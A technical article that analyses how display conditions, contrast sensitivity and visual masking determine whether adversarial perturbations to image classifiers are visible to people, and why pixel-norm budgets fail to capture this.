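Rounding an image to 8 bits per channel removes pixel changes smaller than half a level. The smallest perturbations in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022), a study of monkey neurons that also tested detection in people, have an L2 length of 1. Spread over a 224×224 colour image, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.66 levels. An 8-bit copy would lose many of the smaller changes in such a pattern and enlarge others.

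Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 255, and software clips those that do not. Sen and colleagues avoided clipping in most of their test patterns by raising values below 128 and lowering the rest. Elsayed and colleagues compressed their clean photographs into the range from 40 to 215, which left room for perturbations of up to 40 levels. The compression also removed the darkest greys, where a change of a given number of levels produces the most contrast.

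JPEG compression changes an image more than rounding does. The encoder divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step, usually with larger steps for finer patterns. In the usual scaling, a pattern that varies in both directions and swings 8 levels up and down has a strength of 32. A step larger than 64 rounds this to zero if the photograph itself contains none of that pattern. The example table for brightness in the JPEG standard has steps that large for many of the finest patterns. But the encoder also rounds away some of the photograph's own detail, which can change individual pixel values by more than 8 levels. A JPEG copy may therefore exceed the budget even though it has lost much of the perturbation.

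Screens can also lose precision. A panel with 6 bits per colour has only 64 steps, each about four levels wide. It imitates the levels in between by dithering, which mixes neighbouring steps across nearby pixels or successive frames. A one-level change then alters how often a pixel shows the brighter step. Stokes and colleagues describe a more drastic case from early Windows computers, which dithered pictures down to 16 colours. Because the eye averages the light of the mixed dots, the effective gamma of these systems was about 1.8 instead of 2.2.

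The way a screen is dimmed can affect whether small pixel changes are displayed at all. The International Telecommunication Union's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), a standard for image tests with human observers, prefers dimming an LCD by its backlight to scaling down the signal. Halving the light by scaling the signal on a gamma-2.2 screen would reduce the 256 levels to 187, and about a quarter of all one-level changes would disappear unless the screen dithered them.

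If the image or the monitor has a colour profile, software can also convert the stored colour values before displaying them. If the monitor has no profile, the values go to the screen unconverted, and Stokes and colleagues expected the results to vary tremendously between devices.

### Pixels per degree

Vision researchers measure the size of a pattern by the angle it covers at the eye. A pattern that fits $f$ light-dark cycles into one degree has a frequency of $f$ cycles per degree. For a screen with $D$ pixels per inch at a distance of $d$ centimetres, the number of pixels per degree is

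$$\frac{D}{2.54} \times 2d\tan(0.5^\circ) \approx 0.0069\,D\,d$$

A desktop screen with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 cm, has about 40 pixels per degree. The finest pattern it can show alternates light and dark pixels, so one cycle takes two pixels and the limit is about 20 cycles per degree. Doubling the distance doubles both figures and halves the angle the image covers.

The ITU standard defines a design viewing distance, at which neighbouring pixels are one sixtieth of a degree apart, or 60 pixels per degree. At that distance, the screen can show at most 30 cycles per degree. The design distance is 3.2 times the picture height for a screen of 1,920×1,080 pixels, and 91 cm for the 96-pixel-per-inch screen. To a person at an ordinary desk, each pixel on that screen therefore looks about one and a half times as wide as it would from the design distance.

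A phone screen with 460 pixels per inch, viewed from 30 cm, has about 95 pixels per degree. If an app shows one image pixel on each screen pixel, the finest perturbation is at about 47 cycles per degree. Web browsers usually enlarge images on such screens, so the fineness of the pattern also depends on the enlargement.

### Enlarging and shrinking

CIFAR-10 images make the effect of enlargement easy to see. At 96 pixels per inch, an image of 32×32 pixels is less than a centimetre wide, so anyone who wants to look at it properly has to enlarge it. The simplest method, pixel replication, repeats each pixel in a uniform block. At 60 cm, the scale of the image then changes as follows:

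| Enlargement | Width at the eye | Fastest alternation of image pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 degrees | 20 cycles per degree |
| 2 times | 1.6 degrees | 10 cycles per degree |
| 4 times | 3.2 degrees | 5 cycles per degree |
| 8 times | 6.5 degrees | 2.5 cycles per degree |

Sharif and colleagues showed participants thumbnails from CIFAR-10 and MNIST at their original size and enlarged two and four times. On the desktop screen in this example, the finest CIFAR-10 perturbations would drop from 20 cycles per degree at the original size to 5 at the largest, although the stored perturbation is the same. People need much less contrast to see a pattern at 5 cycles per degree than at 20.

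Eightfold enlargement by pixel replication limits the pattern's repetition rate to 2.5 cycles per degree, but the sharp edges of the replicated blocks add higher spatial frequencies. Stripes one image pixel wide become a square wave whose main component, at 2.5 cycles per degree, has 1.27 times the amplitude of the stripes. The next components, at about 7.4, 12.4 and 17.3 cycles per degree, have a third, a fifth and a seventh of the main component's amplitude.

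Smooth interpolation fills the space between the original pixels with intermediate values, which blurs the blocks. Linear interpolation turns the same stripes into a triangle wave. The main component stays at 2.5 cycles per degree, but its amplitude drops to 0.81 times that of the stripes, about 36% less than under replication. The next component has a ninth of the main component's amplitude. Two viewers of the same enlarged CIFAR-10 image can therefore see different patterns if their software uses different methods.

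Shrinking an image can remove a perturbation. If software halves the width and height by averaging each group of four pixels, a pattern that alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel averages to zero. A uniform shift of 8 levels remains, even though it has the same L2 and L-infinity norms.

Enlarging an image also raises the perturbation's L2 norm, because the copy has more values. If software replaces each pixel with an 8×8 block of copies, a CIFAR-10 perturbation at the L2 limit of 0.5 has an L2 norm of 4 on the enlarged copy, while its L-infinity norm stays the same. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* gives the general rule that a $p$-norm budget has to grow with $n^{1/p}$, where $n$ is the number of values, to keep the average change per value constant. The rule makes budgets comparable between image sizes, but it doesn't predict how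 coarse the perturbation will look, which depends on the picture's size on the screen and the viewer's distance from it.

### Building the viewing conditions into an attack

An attacker can include the screen and the viewer in the calculation. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, limit each of the 64 wave patterns in an 8×8 block separately. Their basic limit for a pattern is

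$$t = \frac{255\,T}{2\,c_1 c_2\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})}$$

where $T$ is the smallest difference in light that a model of human vision predicts people will see, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are scaling constants of the transform. The model needs the frequency of the pattern, the brightness of the background and the viewing distance, for which Deng and Karam suggest 60 cm as an example. Anyone who wants to use the formula thus has to specify a screen and a seat.

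The formula converts light to levels as if the two were proportional. This is a close approximation at the brightness Deng and Karam use, that of a mid-grey background. At grey 128, one level on a gamma-2.2 screen changes the light by only 4% less than it would if the two were proportional. One level produces less than a fifth of the predicted change at grey 32 and nearly twice the predicted change at grey 224.

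Elsayed and colleagues built the viewing conditions into their ten classifiers. Human vision is sharpest in the middle of the visual field, so they put a layer in front of each network that blurs the image increasingly towards the edges. They set the amount of blur from the size of the picture, the viewer's distance and measurements of the macaque visual system. Fine detail that a person looking at the centre could not resolve therefore did little to help the attack. They wanted to influence people, so they chose perturbations of 32 levels, which observers could notice.

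### What human studies controlled

ITU standard BT.500 sets out what a laboratory should control. The room should be dim, and the screen's white should be between 70 and 250 cd/m². The background behind the screen should be about 15% as bright as that white. There should be at least 15 observers with normal colour vision and normal eyesight, with glasses if necessary. Experimenters should switch off all image processing in consumer displays and report the size, make and model of the screen.

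The standard also limits the light from an inactive screen to 2% of white. This is probably strict for television, but if the whole 2% is reflected light, the contrast of an 8-level change around grey 32 falls from 51% to 18%. Two laboratories could therefore both follow BT.500 and show their observers quite different patterns in the shadows, so a study of small perturbations would benefit from reporting the measured black level too.

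*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) followed an earlier edition of the standard. Its 18 observers, all screened for eyesight and colour vision, looked at a 27-inch monitor in a room with controlled lighting and mid-grey walls. The researchers cropped photographs to 299×299 pixels rather than resizing them, because resizing can introduce its own distortions.

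Observers sat about seven picture heights from the screen. If "picture" means the photograph, they were about 65 cm from a full-HD screen and saw about 37 pixels per degree. If it means the whole monitor, they were 2.4 metres away and saw about 130 pixels per degree. The shorter distance is more plausible for photographs shown side by side on a desktop monitor, but the angular size of every perturbation differs by more than a factor of three between the two interpretations.

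Elsayed and colleagues, who specify the monitor model, seated people 61 cm from the screen in a dimmed room. The pictures were 15.24 cm wide and covered 14.2 degrees of visual angle. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022), which compares human vision with the features that robust classifiers learn, describes a chin rest 50 cm from a screen with 3,440 pixels across 80 cm, or about 37 pixels per degree.

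Researchers lose most of this control in online studies. In the 2022 study of monkey neurons, 50 people recruited through Mechanical Turk saw pairs of images for a tenth of a second each. The reported image size of about 8 degrees is an estimate based on assumptions about typical monitors and viewing distances. A participant who sat at half the assumed distance would have seen an image about twice as wide, with a pattern half as fine.

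| Study | Screen and room | Distance | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezza and colleagues | Named monitor, controlled light | About 7 picture heights | 299×299, cropped |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Named monitor, dimmed room | 61 cm | 14.2 degrees |
| *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* | 34-inch monitor, stated resolution | 50 cm, chin rest | Angle calculated from pixels |
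| *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* | Participants' own | Assumed | About 8 degrees, assumed |
| Sen and colleagues | Participants' own, no phones | Participants' choice | 299×299 |
| Sharif and colleagues | Participants' own | Participants' choice | Thumbnails at three sizes |
| *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* | Participants' own | Participants' choice | 224×224 |

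Sen and colleagues asked each participant to adjust several kinds of perturbation on the same device, so a dim laptop or a sunny window affected all of that person's trials. Their finding that equal norms do not look equally different holds despite the uncontrolled screens, because it rests on comparisons between patterns that the same people saw. The thresholds themselves are harder to apply to other viewing conditions. A median of 4 levels from a group of online participants is an average over unknown contrasts and pattern sizes. It may be a fair guide to what people notice on their own computers, which is often what matters for an image on the web, but it can't be converted into a contrast or a number of cycles per degree.

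## Contrast sensitivity and the scale of a pattern

People need about nine times as much contrast to see stripes at 20 cycles per degree as at 2.5. Vision researchers measure these contrast thresholds with gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes whose brightness varies smoothly around a constant average. Each grating has a single frequency, and any image is a sum of gratings of different frequencies, strengths and orientations, so thresholds for gratings are a reasonable starting point for predicting when people will see a more complicated pattern, including an adversarial one.

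### Measuring thresholds with gratings

Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, showed gratings on a cathode-ray tube with an average brightness of 500 cd/m². The stripes came and went every two seconds while the average light stayed the same, and the observer adjusted their contrast until he could barely detect them. Campbell and Robson were the only observers. They usually looked with one eye through an artificial pupil 2.5 mm wide, and made five or ten settings for each threshold. Because the observer decided what counted as barely detectable, these thresholds, unlike forced-choice thresholds, do not correspond to a fixed percentage of correct answers. But a steady criterion should affect all of a person's thresholds in much the same way and leave the shape of the contrast sensitivity curve intact.

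In a field two degrees wide, sensitivity (the inverse of threshold contrast) was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies. The small field caused part of the drop at low frequencies, since thresholds rise when fewer than about four cycles are visible. Widening the field to 10 degrees considerably raised sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree, but the coarsest gratings were still harder to see.

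Sensitivity to fine patterns falls largely because the optics of the eye blur narrow stripes before the light reaches the retina. It falls for coarse patterns because of lateral inhibition, in which nerve cells in the visual system suppress their neighbours, so the signals from a broad area of nearly even light largely cancel. According to *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), this inhibition is weak when a pattern changes over time, and sensitivity to coarse patterns then stays high. A coarse perturbation could therefore be hard to see in a still image but easy to see in a flicker test.

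Ashraf and colleagues fitted *castleCSF*, a model of the whole contrast sensitivity function, to 18 published datasets. It predicts sensitivity from the pattern's frequency, size, colour and flicker rate, the brightness and colour of the background, and the distance from the centre of gaze. Its typical error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5, which is about how much people differ from one another. Absolute sensitivity depended on the procedure and the viewing conditions, so the researchers had to let each dataset shift up or down to combine them, which leaves the height of the curve less well established than its shape.

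### The curve as a formula

A simpler formula covers still, grey, horizontal or vertical gratings. With the parameters in *A Psychophysically Oriented Saliency Map Prediction Model* (2020), a paper on predicting where people look in a picture, the sensitivity at $f$ cycles per degree is

$$S(f) = 330.74\left(e^{-f/7.28} - 0.837\,e^{-f^2/1.809^2}\right)$$

The first exponential makes sensitivity decline as patterns get finer, and the second subtracts sensitivity for coarse patterns. Sensitivity peaks at about 201, at 3 cycles per degree. The last column of the table converts the threshold contrast into levels above and below grey 128, on a screen with a gamma of 2.2.

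| Cycles per degree | Sensitivity | Threshold contrast | Threshold in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52 | 1.9% | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 194 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 110 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 4.7% | 2.7 |

At middle spatial frequencies, people can see gratings with lower contrast than the smallest step of an 8-bit file produces. This applies to a careful observer and a plain grey background. The detail in a photograph usually raises the detection threshold.

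Sensitivity to colour follows a different curve. Ashraf and colleagues model vision as three mechanisms, which respond to differences between light and dark, red and green, and yellow and violet. The two colour mechanisms have much weaker lateral inhibition, so sensitivity to colour differences is highest for broad areas and declines as the pattern becomes finer. Perturbations are therefore easier to hide in fine colour noise, and some attacks exploit this by limiting a colour distance instead of a pixel norm. Oh, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in human optics explain idiosyncratic patterns in the red-green spatial contrast*, trace individual differences in the red-green curve to the optics of the eye.

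### Why no L2 ball fits

The curve is enough to show that an L2 budget cannot separate visible from invisible changes. A perturbation of $n$ values is a sum of $n$ frequency components with strengths $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which can be scaled so that their squares add up to the square of the L2 norm:

$$\sum_k a_k^2 = \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

An L2 budget is therefore a sphere in the space of components just as it is in the space of pixels. Now suppose that the visibility $V$ of the perturbation is also a sum of squares, but with each component weighted by the observer's sensitivity to it:

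$$V^2 = \sum_k (S_k a_k)^2$$

with $V = 1$ at the detection threshold. (On a flat grey background, contrast is nearly proportional to the change in levels, so $S_k$ can absorb the conversion.) Ashraf and colleagues combine the three colour mechanisms in this way. Ahumada and Watson, in *A spatial standard observer based on contrast energy*, propose estimating thresholds for arbitrary targets from contrast energy, which is likewise a sum of squares.

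If all components but one are zero, the remaining one reaches the threshold at $a_k = 1/S_k$. The changes at threshold therefore form an ellipsoid with radii $1/S_k$. Its longest radius belongs to the component people see worst and its shortest to the one they see best, so

$$\frac{\text{longest radius}}{\text{shortest radius}} = \frac{S_{\max}}{S_{\min}}$$

Between 0.5 and 20 cycles per degree, the formula gives a ratio of 201 to 21, or about 9.5. A sphere small enough to exclude every visible change also excludes invisible fine patterns as large as 9.5 times its radius. A sphere large enough to contain every invisible change also admits patterns at 9.5 times their threshold. On a desktop screen with 40 pixels per degree, diagonal patterns reach 28 cycles per degree and the ratio is about 30. Components too fine for the eye to resolve have no threshold, so the ellipsoid has no boundary in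 those directions.

An L-infinity budget also does not account for the scale of a pattern. The budget is a cube aligned with the pixel axes. With a budget of 8 levels, a uniform shift of 8 levels and a checkerboard of single pixels at plus and minus 8 both lie at corners of the cube, equally far from its centre.

### Pooling across channels

A sum of squares overstates how much weak components add to one another's visibility. Campbell and Robson found that the visual system behaves like a set of channels, each responding to a limited range of frequencies. Their evidence came from square-wave gratings, the sharp stripes that pixel replication produces. The main component of a square wave has 4/π, or 1.273, times the amplitude of the stripes. Observers were 1.28 times as sensitive to square waves as to sine waves, about the ratio expected if the finer components contributed nothing. They could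 tell the two apart only when the component at three times the frequency reached its own threshold. For a grating at 8 cycles per degree, that took about 40 times the contrast needed to see the grating at all.

Models of detection allow for such channels by replacing the squares with a higher power β:

$$V = \left( \sum_k |S_k a_k|^\beta \right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 2, two equally visible components reach the threshold together when each is at 71% of its own threshold. The figure rises to 84% with β = 4, and would be 100% if the channels were fully independent. For a hundred components, the corresponding figures are 10%, 32% and 100%. Campbell and Robson's results fit a higher exponent better. For a square wave at 1.4 cycles per degree, the sensitivity formula predicts that the next component would raise sensitivity by 12% with β = 2, but by less than 2% with β = 4. The measured ratios showed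 no systematic rise above 1.273 until the frequency fell below about 0.8 cycles per degree.

In *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*, Watson and Ahumada (2005) fitted models with this kind of pooling to thresholds for 43 patterns from each of 16 observers. The pooling exponents in use are mostly between 3 and 4. Ashraf and colleagues use 3.01 to predict thresholds for plain discs. They calculate a disc's visibility from the peak of the sensitivity curve and the length of the disc's edge.

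Baldwin and Meese, in *Summation of Contrast Across the Visual*, found an exponent of about 4 for gratings of different sizes. They first measured how each participant's sensitivity declined away from the centre of gaze, then raised the contrast there to compensate. The threshold still fell only as the inverse fourth root of the area. They explain this with a model in which the visual system squares the local contrast $c$ and adds up the results, along with internal noise from every place it monitors. Over $m$ places, the signal grows as $mc^2$ and the noise as $\sqrt{m}$. Their ratio is $c^2\sqrt{m}$, so the contrast needed for a fixed ratio falls as $m^{-1/4}$.

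These exponents describe pooling over the outputs of channels, each of which has already combined many neighbouring pixels and weighted the result by sensitivity. They do not by themselves support using a pixel norm with $p$ of 3 or 4, although a pixel 3-norm fit people's judgments best in one experiment with adversarial images. A pixel norm ignores the arrangement and signs of the changes, which determine whether a pattern is coarse or fine. Raising β also does not change the radii along the component axes. Each component on its own still reaches the threshold at $1/S_k$, and the ratio of the longest radius to the shortest remains $S_{\max}/S_{\min}$.

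Even for one kind of grating, the best exponent depends on the grating's size. In Ashraf and colleagues' model, sensitivity to a small patch grows with the square root of its area, so the L2 norm at threshold stays constant. Beyond a critical area, which is smaller for finer patterns, sensitivity levels off and the threshold becomes a fixed contrast, which corresponds to a fixed L-infinity norm.

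### Four perturbations with the same norm

A flat image of 299×299 pixels at grey 128 is shown on a screen with 40 pixels per degree of visual angle. If every pixel value changes by exactly 8 levels, every $p$-norm of the perturbation is fixed, and only the arrangement of increases and decreases can vary.

| Perturbation | Frequency (cycles per degree) | Contrast | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
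| Uniform shift | None within the image | None within the image | Nothing to detect without a reference |
| Stripes 8 pixels wide | 2.5 | 17% (main component) | 34 |
| Stripes 1 pixel wide | 20 | 17% (main component) | 3.7 |
| Random sign at each pixel | All, up to 28 | 14% (root mean square) | About 13 |

As a multiple of the detection threshold, the contrast of the coarse stripes is nine times that of the fine ones. Under a budget of 2 levels, the fine stripes would be just below their threshold, but coarse stripes of a single level would still be at four times theirs. If the viewer moves back from 60 cm to 120 cm, the 8-level fine stripes reach 40 cycles per degree and are at only a quarter of their threshold. The 8-level coarse stripes, now at 5 cycles per degree, are still at 29 times theirs.

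The formula doesn't apply to the uniform shift, which has no pattern. If the shifted image touched an unshifted copy, the edge between them would have a contrast of 6.7%, about 13 times the lowest threshold on the curve. If a gap separated them, the viewer would have to compare two greys without a shared edge.

The random signs approximate FGSM, which also changes nearly every value by the full budget. Such noise has equal energy at all frequencies the screen can show, and much of it is at fine scales, where people see poorly. The figure of 13 comes from weighting each frequency by the formula and adding the squares. With β = 4 and channels that each span a doubling of frequency, the figure falls to about 10, so for this noise the exponent matters much less than the sensitivity curve. FGSM sets the sign of each colour value separately. If those signs were independent, the variation in luminance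 would be about 25% weaker, and the rest of the perturbation would be fine colour noise. Real FGSM patterns are not random, and wherever neighbouring pixels tend to share a sign, some of the energy shifts to coarser, more visible frequencies.

According to this calculation, noise on plain grey becomes visible at less than one level. People who viewed Sen and colleagues' panda photograph noticed an FGSM pattern only at 4 levels, but they used their own screens and the photograph was full of fur and leaves.

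### Low-frequency attacks

Several attacks have concentrated on coarse patterns while staying within a pixel-norm budget. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) describes two of them. Guo and colleagues (2018) searched randomly among low-frequency components, guided only by the classifier's outputs. Sharma and colleagues (2019) showed that low-frequency perturbations defeat both ordinary and defended classifiers.

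Sharma and colleagues write in their abstract that low-frequency perturbations are perceptible at 16/255. Deng and Karam write that people can easily see them even when the norm is small. Neither group tested observers, but the sensitivity curve supports their claims. On plain grey, a smooth grating of plus and minus 16 levels has 52 times its threshold contrast at 2.5 cycles per degree and 14 times even at 0.5. A photograph would hide some of the grating. A viewer without the original might also see a broad, blurry change but take it for shading or uneven light.

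A low frequency in an image file need not be low for the eye. Deng and Karam divide images into blocks of 8×8 pixels and assume a screen with 33 pixels per degree. The coarsest pattern other than a flat one has half a cycle per block, which is 2.1 cycles per degree. Their low-frequency group extends to about 6 cycles per degree, so it covers the range in which people see best.

### Budgets that depend on frequency

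Deng and Karam's separate limits for the 64 wave patterns in a block rest on a formula by Ahumada and Peterson, which gives the smallest visible difference in light:

$$\log_{10} T = \log_{10} \frac{T_{\min}}{r + (1-r)\cos^2\theta} + K\,(\log_{10} f - \log_{10} f_{\min})^2$$

For their screen, with a white of 175 cd/m² and a mid-grey background, the lowest threshold $T_{\min}$ is 0.93 cd/m² at a frequency $f_{\min}$ of 5.4 cycles per degree, and $K$ = 2.87. The angle $\theta$ is zero for horizontal and vertical patterns and 90 degrees for fully diagonal ones. With $r$ = 0.7, fully diagonal patterns need 1.4 times as much light difference as horizontal and vertical ones. The formula is unsuitable for very coarse patterns. At 0.5 cycles per degree, it would require a contrast of more than 1,000%, so Deng and Karam give the flat pattern the threshold of the coarsest stripes.

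In Deng and Karam's paper on texture recognition, which uses the same constants, the thresholds for the 64 patterns run from 3.2 to 34.4 in units of pattern strength, a ratio of about 11. In levels up and down, a selection looks like this:

| Pattern in the 8×8 block | Cycles per degree | Threshold (strength) | Threshold (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| Half a cycle, one direction | 2.1 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
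| Half a cycle by one and a half | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Two cycles by two | 11.7 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Three and a half cycles by three and a half | 20.4 | 34.4 | 8.6 |

Limits of this kind match the eye's sensitivity better than a single number does, but a perturbation can stay within all of them and still be visible. Each limit applies separately, so an attack may push all 64 patterns to their thresholds at once. With β = 4, that puts a single block at 2.8 times its combined threshold, before any pooling across blocks. In their work on ordinary photographs, Deng and Karam also double every limit, which raises the figure to 5.7.

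The texture paper adjusts the limits further. For five of its six datasets, the settings remove most of the perturbation at frequencies well below 4 cycles per degree and let the finest patterns exceed the thresholds by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The attack is universal: it adds the same perturbation to every image, so it cannot adapt to what a particular image would hide.

Restricting coarse patterns weakened the attack only a little. Using only middle and high frequencies, Deng and Karam changed a classifier's output for 91.7% of ordinary photographs. Middle frequencies alone did slightly better than a standard universal attack with a pixel limit of 10 levels. On one texture dataset, the mean success rate across four classifiers was 85.6%, compared with 80.9% for the best competing attack. On another, it was 74.3%, compared with 76.4%.

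The evidence that these perturbations are harder to see is weaker, and Deng and Karam did not test any of it with observers. When they replaced the thresholds with one constant for all frequencies and kept the success rate similar, the printed examples looked worse to them. Their method also mostly did better on a score of texture similarity. In one case a rival method's perturbation scored better even though they considered it clearly more visible, which they attributed to the score not capturing colour distortion.

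## Masking by brightness and texture

The brightness and texture of a background both affect how easily people notice noise in it. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) reprints a pair of photographs with the same amount of noise, one with noise in the sky and the other with noise on some rocks, where it is harder to see. A pixel norm has the same value for both changes because it doesn't account for the background.

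### Weber's law and dark regions

According to Weber's law, the smallest difference in light that people notice is a fixed fraction of the light already there:

$$\Delta L = k L$$

On a screen with a gamma of 2.2, the threshold would then be a fixed percentage of the grey value, so the same change in grey value would be easiest to see in dark areas.

The law fails in the dark. The visual system has noise of its own, which does not fade with the light, so a fixed fraction of a very dim background eventually becomes too small to stand out. Models of image quality usually allow for this. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, a paper on an attack that changes a few pixels, use a formula from video coding for the threshold, in levels, on a background of grey $v$:

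$$T(v) = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{v/127}\right) + 3 & v \le 127 \\ \dfrac{3}{128}(v - 127) + 3 & v > 127 \end{cases}$$

For greys above 127, this formula is equivalent to Weber's law. The threshold rises from 3 levels at grey 127 to 6 at white, staying at about 2.4% of the grey value, or about 5.3% of the luminance. Below 127, the threshold rises as the grey gets darker and reaches 20 levels at black.

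Reflections on the screen could account for part of the rise. A reflection adds a constant $L_0$ to the background, so Weber's law becomes $\Delta L = k(L + L_0)$. The table uses a $k$ of 5.3% and sets $L_0$ to 5% of white, the office reflection from the section on screens.

| Background | Video-coding formula (levels) | Weber's law, no reflection | Weber's law, office reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
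| Black | 20 | 0 | 17 |
| Grey 32 | 11.5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Grey 64 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Grey 128 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Grey 224 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The reflection alone gives the curve roughly the right shape, with high thresholds near black and the lowest in the middle. It does not explain the formula's values at grey 32 and 64, which are more than twice as high as reflection alone would give. At these levels, the formula is probably a poor guide for a good screen in a dark room. It treats a change of 8 levels around grey 32 as invisible, although such a pattern has a contrast of 51% without reflections.

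### How one pattern hides another

Texture raises thresholds through contrast masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. In the standard experiment, Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, showed observers two flashes, each lasting a fifth of a second. Both contained the same grating, the mask, and one also contained a faint signal grating of 2 cycles per degree. The observer had to pick the flash with the signal. Legge and Foley lowered the signal's contrast after three correct answers at the same contrast and raised it after one error. This procedure converges on the contrast at which observers are right 79% of the time.

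Three practised observers took part. The masks ranged in contrast from 0.05% to 51.2% and in frequency from 1 to 4 cycles per degree. With no mask and gratings 6 degrees wide, the observers needed a contrast of about 0.3% to detect the signal.

The faintest masks made no difference. Somewhat stronger ones lowered the threshold, so the signal was easier to see with the mask than without it. From a mask contrast of about 3% upwards, the threshold $C_t$ rose steadily with the mask contrast $C$:

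$$C_t = (k_f\, C)^{0.62}$$

where $k_f$ depends on the frequency of the mask. Raising the mask contrast sixteenfold, from 3.2% to 51.2%, thus raises the threshold by a factor of 5.6. If Weber's law applied to contrast, the factor would be 16.

The dip at low mask contrasts is a common finding. *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* reports it for all five observers, though it was quite small for one of them at 6 cycles per degree. The masks that helped detection most were themselves barely visible. A perturbation could therefore be easier to see in a photograph with a very faint texture than in a perfectly smooth photograph. The effect is probably small in practice, because adversarial noise spreads over many frequencies, and Legge and Foley found that the effect halves when the mask's frequency differs from the target's by about a quarter of an octave (19%).

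Strong masks work over a wider range of frequencies, but they also work best at the signal's own frequency. By Legge and Foley's values of $k_f$, a mask at half the signal's frequency needs six times the contrast to have the same effect as one at the signal's frequency, and a mask at twice the frequency needs three times. Fine grass should therefore hide fine noise much better than it hides a broad shadow. The range was wider when the gratings were three quarters of a degree across, which suggests that masking by small patches of texture depends less on frequency.

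Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) reported that the strongest masking in such experiments raises the threshold to 5 to 10 times its unmasked value. The threshold for Sen and colleagues' panda photograph is 4 levels, between six and seven times the 0.6 levels calculated for random noise on plain grey. This ratio falls within the reported range, though perhaps partly by luck.

### Divisive normalisation

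The usual explanation starts with a response that does not grow in proportion to contrast. A simple version is

$$r(C) = \frac{C^p}{b + C^q}$$

with $p$ slightly larger than $q$. If people notice a signal when it raises the response by a fixed amount, the threshold is low where this curve is steep and high where it is shallow. At low contrast, $b$ dominates the denominator and the response grows as $C^p$. With $p$ above 1 the curve gets steeper as contrast increases, so a faint mask lowers the threshold. At high contrast $b$ no longer matters and the response grows as $C^{p-q}$. If $p - q$ is 0.4, the slope falls as $C^{-0.6}$ and the threshold rises as $C^{0.6}$, close to the measured exponent of 0.62.

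Legge and Foley used a curve of this kind. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* points out that if the noise in the visual system is constant, no single power function could replace it, because the curve must steepen to produce the dip and flatten to produce the rise.

Divisive normalisation gives a reason for the flattening. The visual system divides the response of each channel by the pooled activity of many channels:

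$$r_i = \frac{C_i^p}{b + \sum_j w_j C_j^q}$$

Here $C_j$ is the contrast in channel $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight in the pool. Watson and Solomon's model in *A Model of Visual Contrast Gain Control and Pattern Masking* uses such a pool and closely fits masking data for small striped patches.

In a clear sky the pool has almost no activity, so the denominator stays near $b$ and a faint perturbation produces its full response. Blades of grass strongly activate the pool, which reduces the response to everything else, including the perturbation. A mask outside the signal's own channel increases only the denominator, so it can raise the threshold but cannot cause a dip in it. The pool also extends across space. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, thresholds 5 and 10 degrees from the centre of gaze rose as the mask grew and then levelled off, so texture away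 from a perturbation can help to hide it.

### A threshold for every pixel

Image engineers combine both effects in a JND map, which estimates how much each pixel can change before people notice. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, use a map from video coding:

$$\text{JND} = TM + LA - C \cdot \min(TM, LA), \qquad C = 0.3$$

$LA$ (luminance adaptation) is the brightness threshold from the formula above, applied to a blurred copy of the image. They omit the final $+\,3$ from the dark half of the formula, which would make the threshold fall to zero at grey 127 and then jump to 3. This is presumably a slip, so the example below uses Liu and colleagues' version.

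$TM$ (texture masking) comes from four small filters, each measuring brightness differences in one direction. The filter for vertical edges, for example, takes the difference between weighted averages of the columns to the left and right of a pixel, using the same weights for both. The largest absolute response is multiplied by a factor from an edge detector, whose output Wang and colleagues blur slightly. Because the two kinds of masking overlap, the last term subtracts 30% of the smaller one.

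Take a smooth patch of sky at grey 200 and a patch of grass made of upright blades, each two pixels wide, that alternate between grey 140 and grey 60. In the sky all four filters give zero, and the threshold is just the luminance term:

$$\frac{3}{128}(200 - 127) + 3 = 4.7 \text{ levels}$$

In the grass, the columns on either side of any pixel differ by 80 levels, so the filter response is 80 everywhere. The average grey is 100, which gives a luminance term of 4.9.

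Turning the response into a texture term requires a scaling constant, which Wang and colleagues do not give. Without one, and with the edge factor at its maximum of 1, the grass would hide changes of 83 levels, twice the variation of the blades. A constant of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, gives more plausible figures.

| | Sky | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance term | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Texture term | 0 | 8.0 |
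| Deduction for overlap | 0 | 1.5 |
| Threshold (levels) | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| 8 levels as a multiple of the threshold | 1.7 | 0.7 |

A uniform budget of 8 levels therefore allows visible noise in the sky and rules out some noise that would be invisible in the grass. If the constant is 0.05, however, the threshold for the grass drops to 7.7, and 8 levels would be just visible there too.

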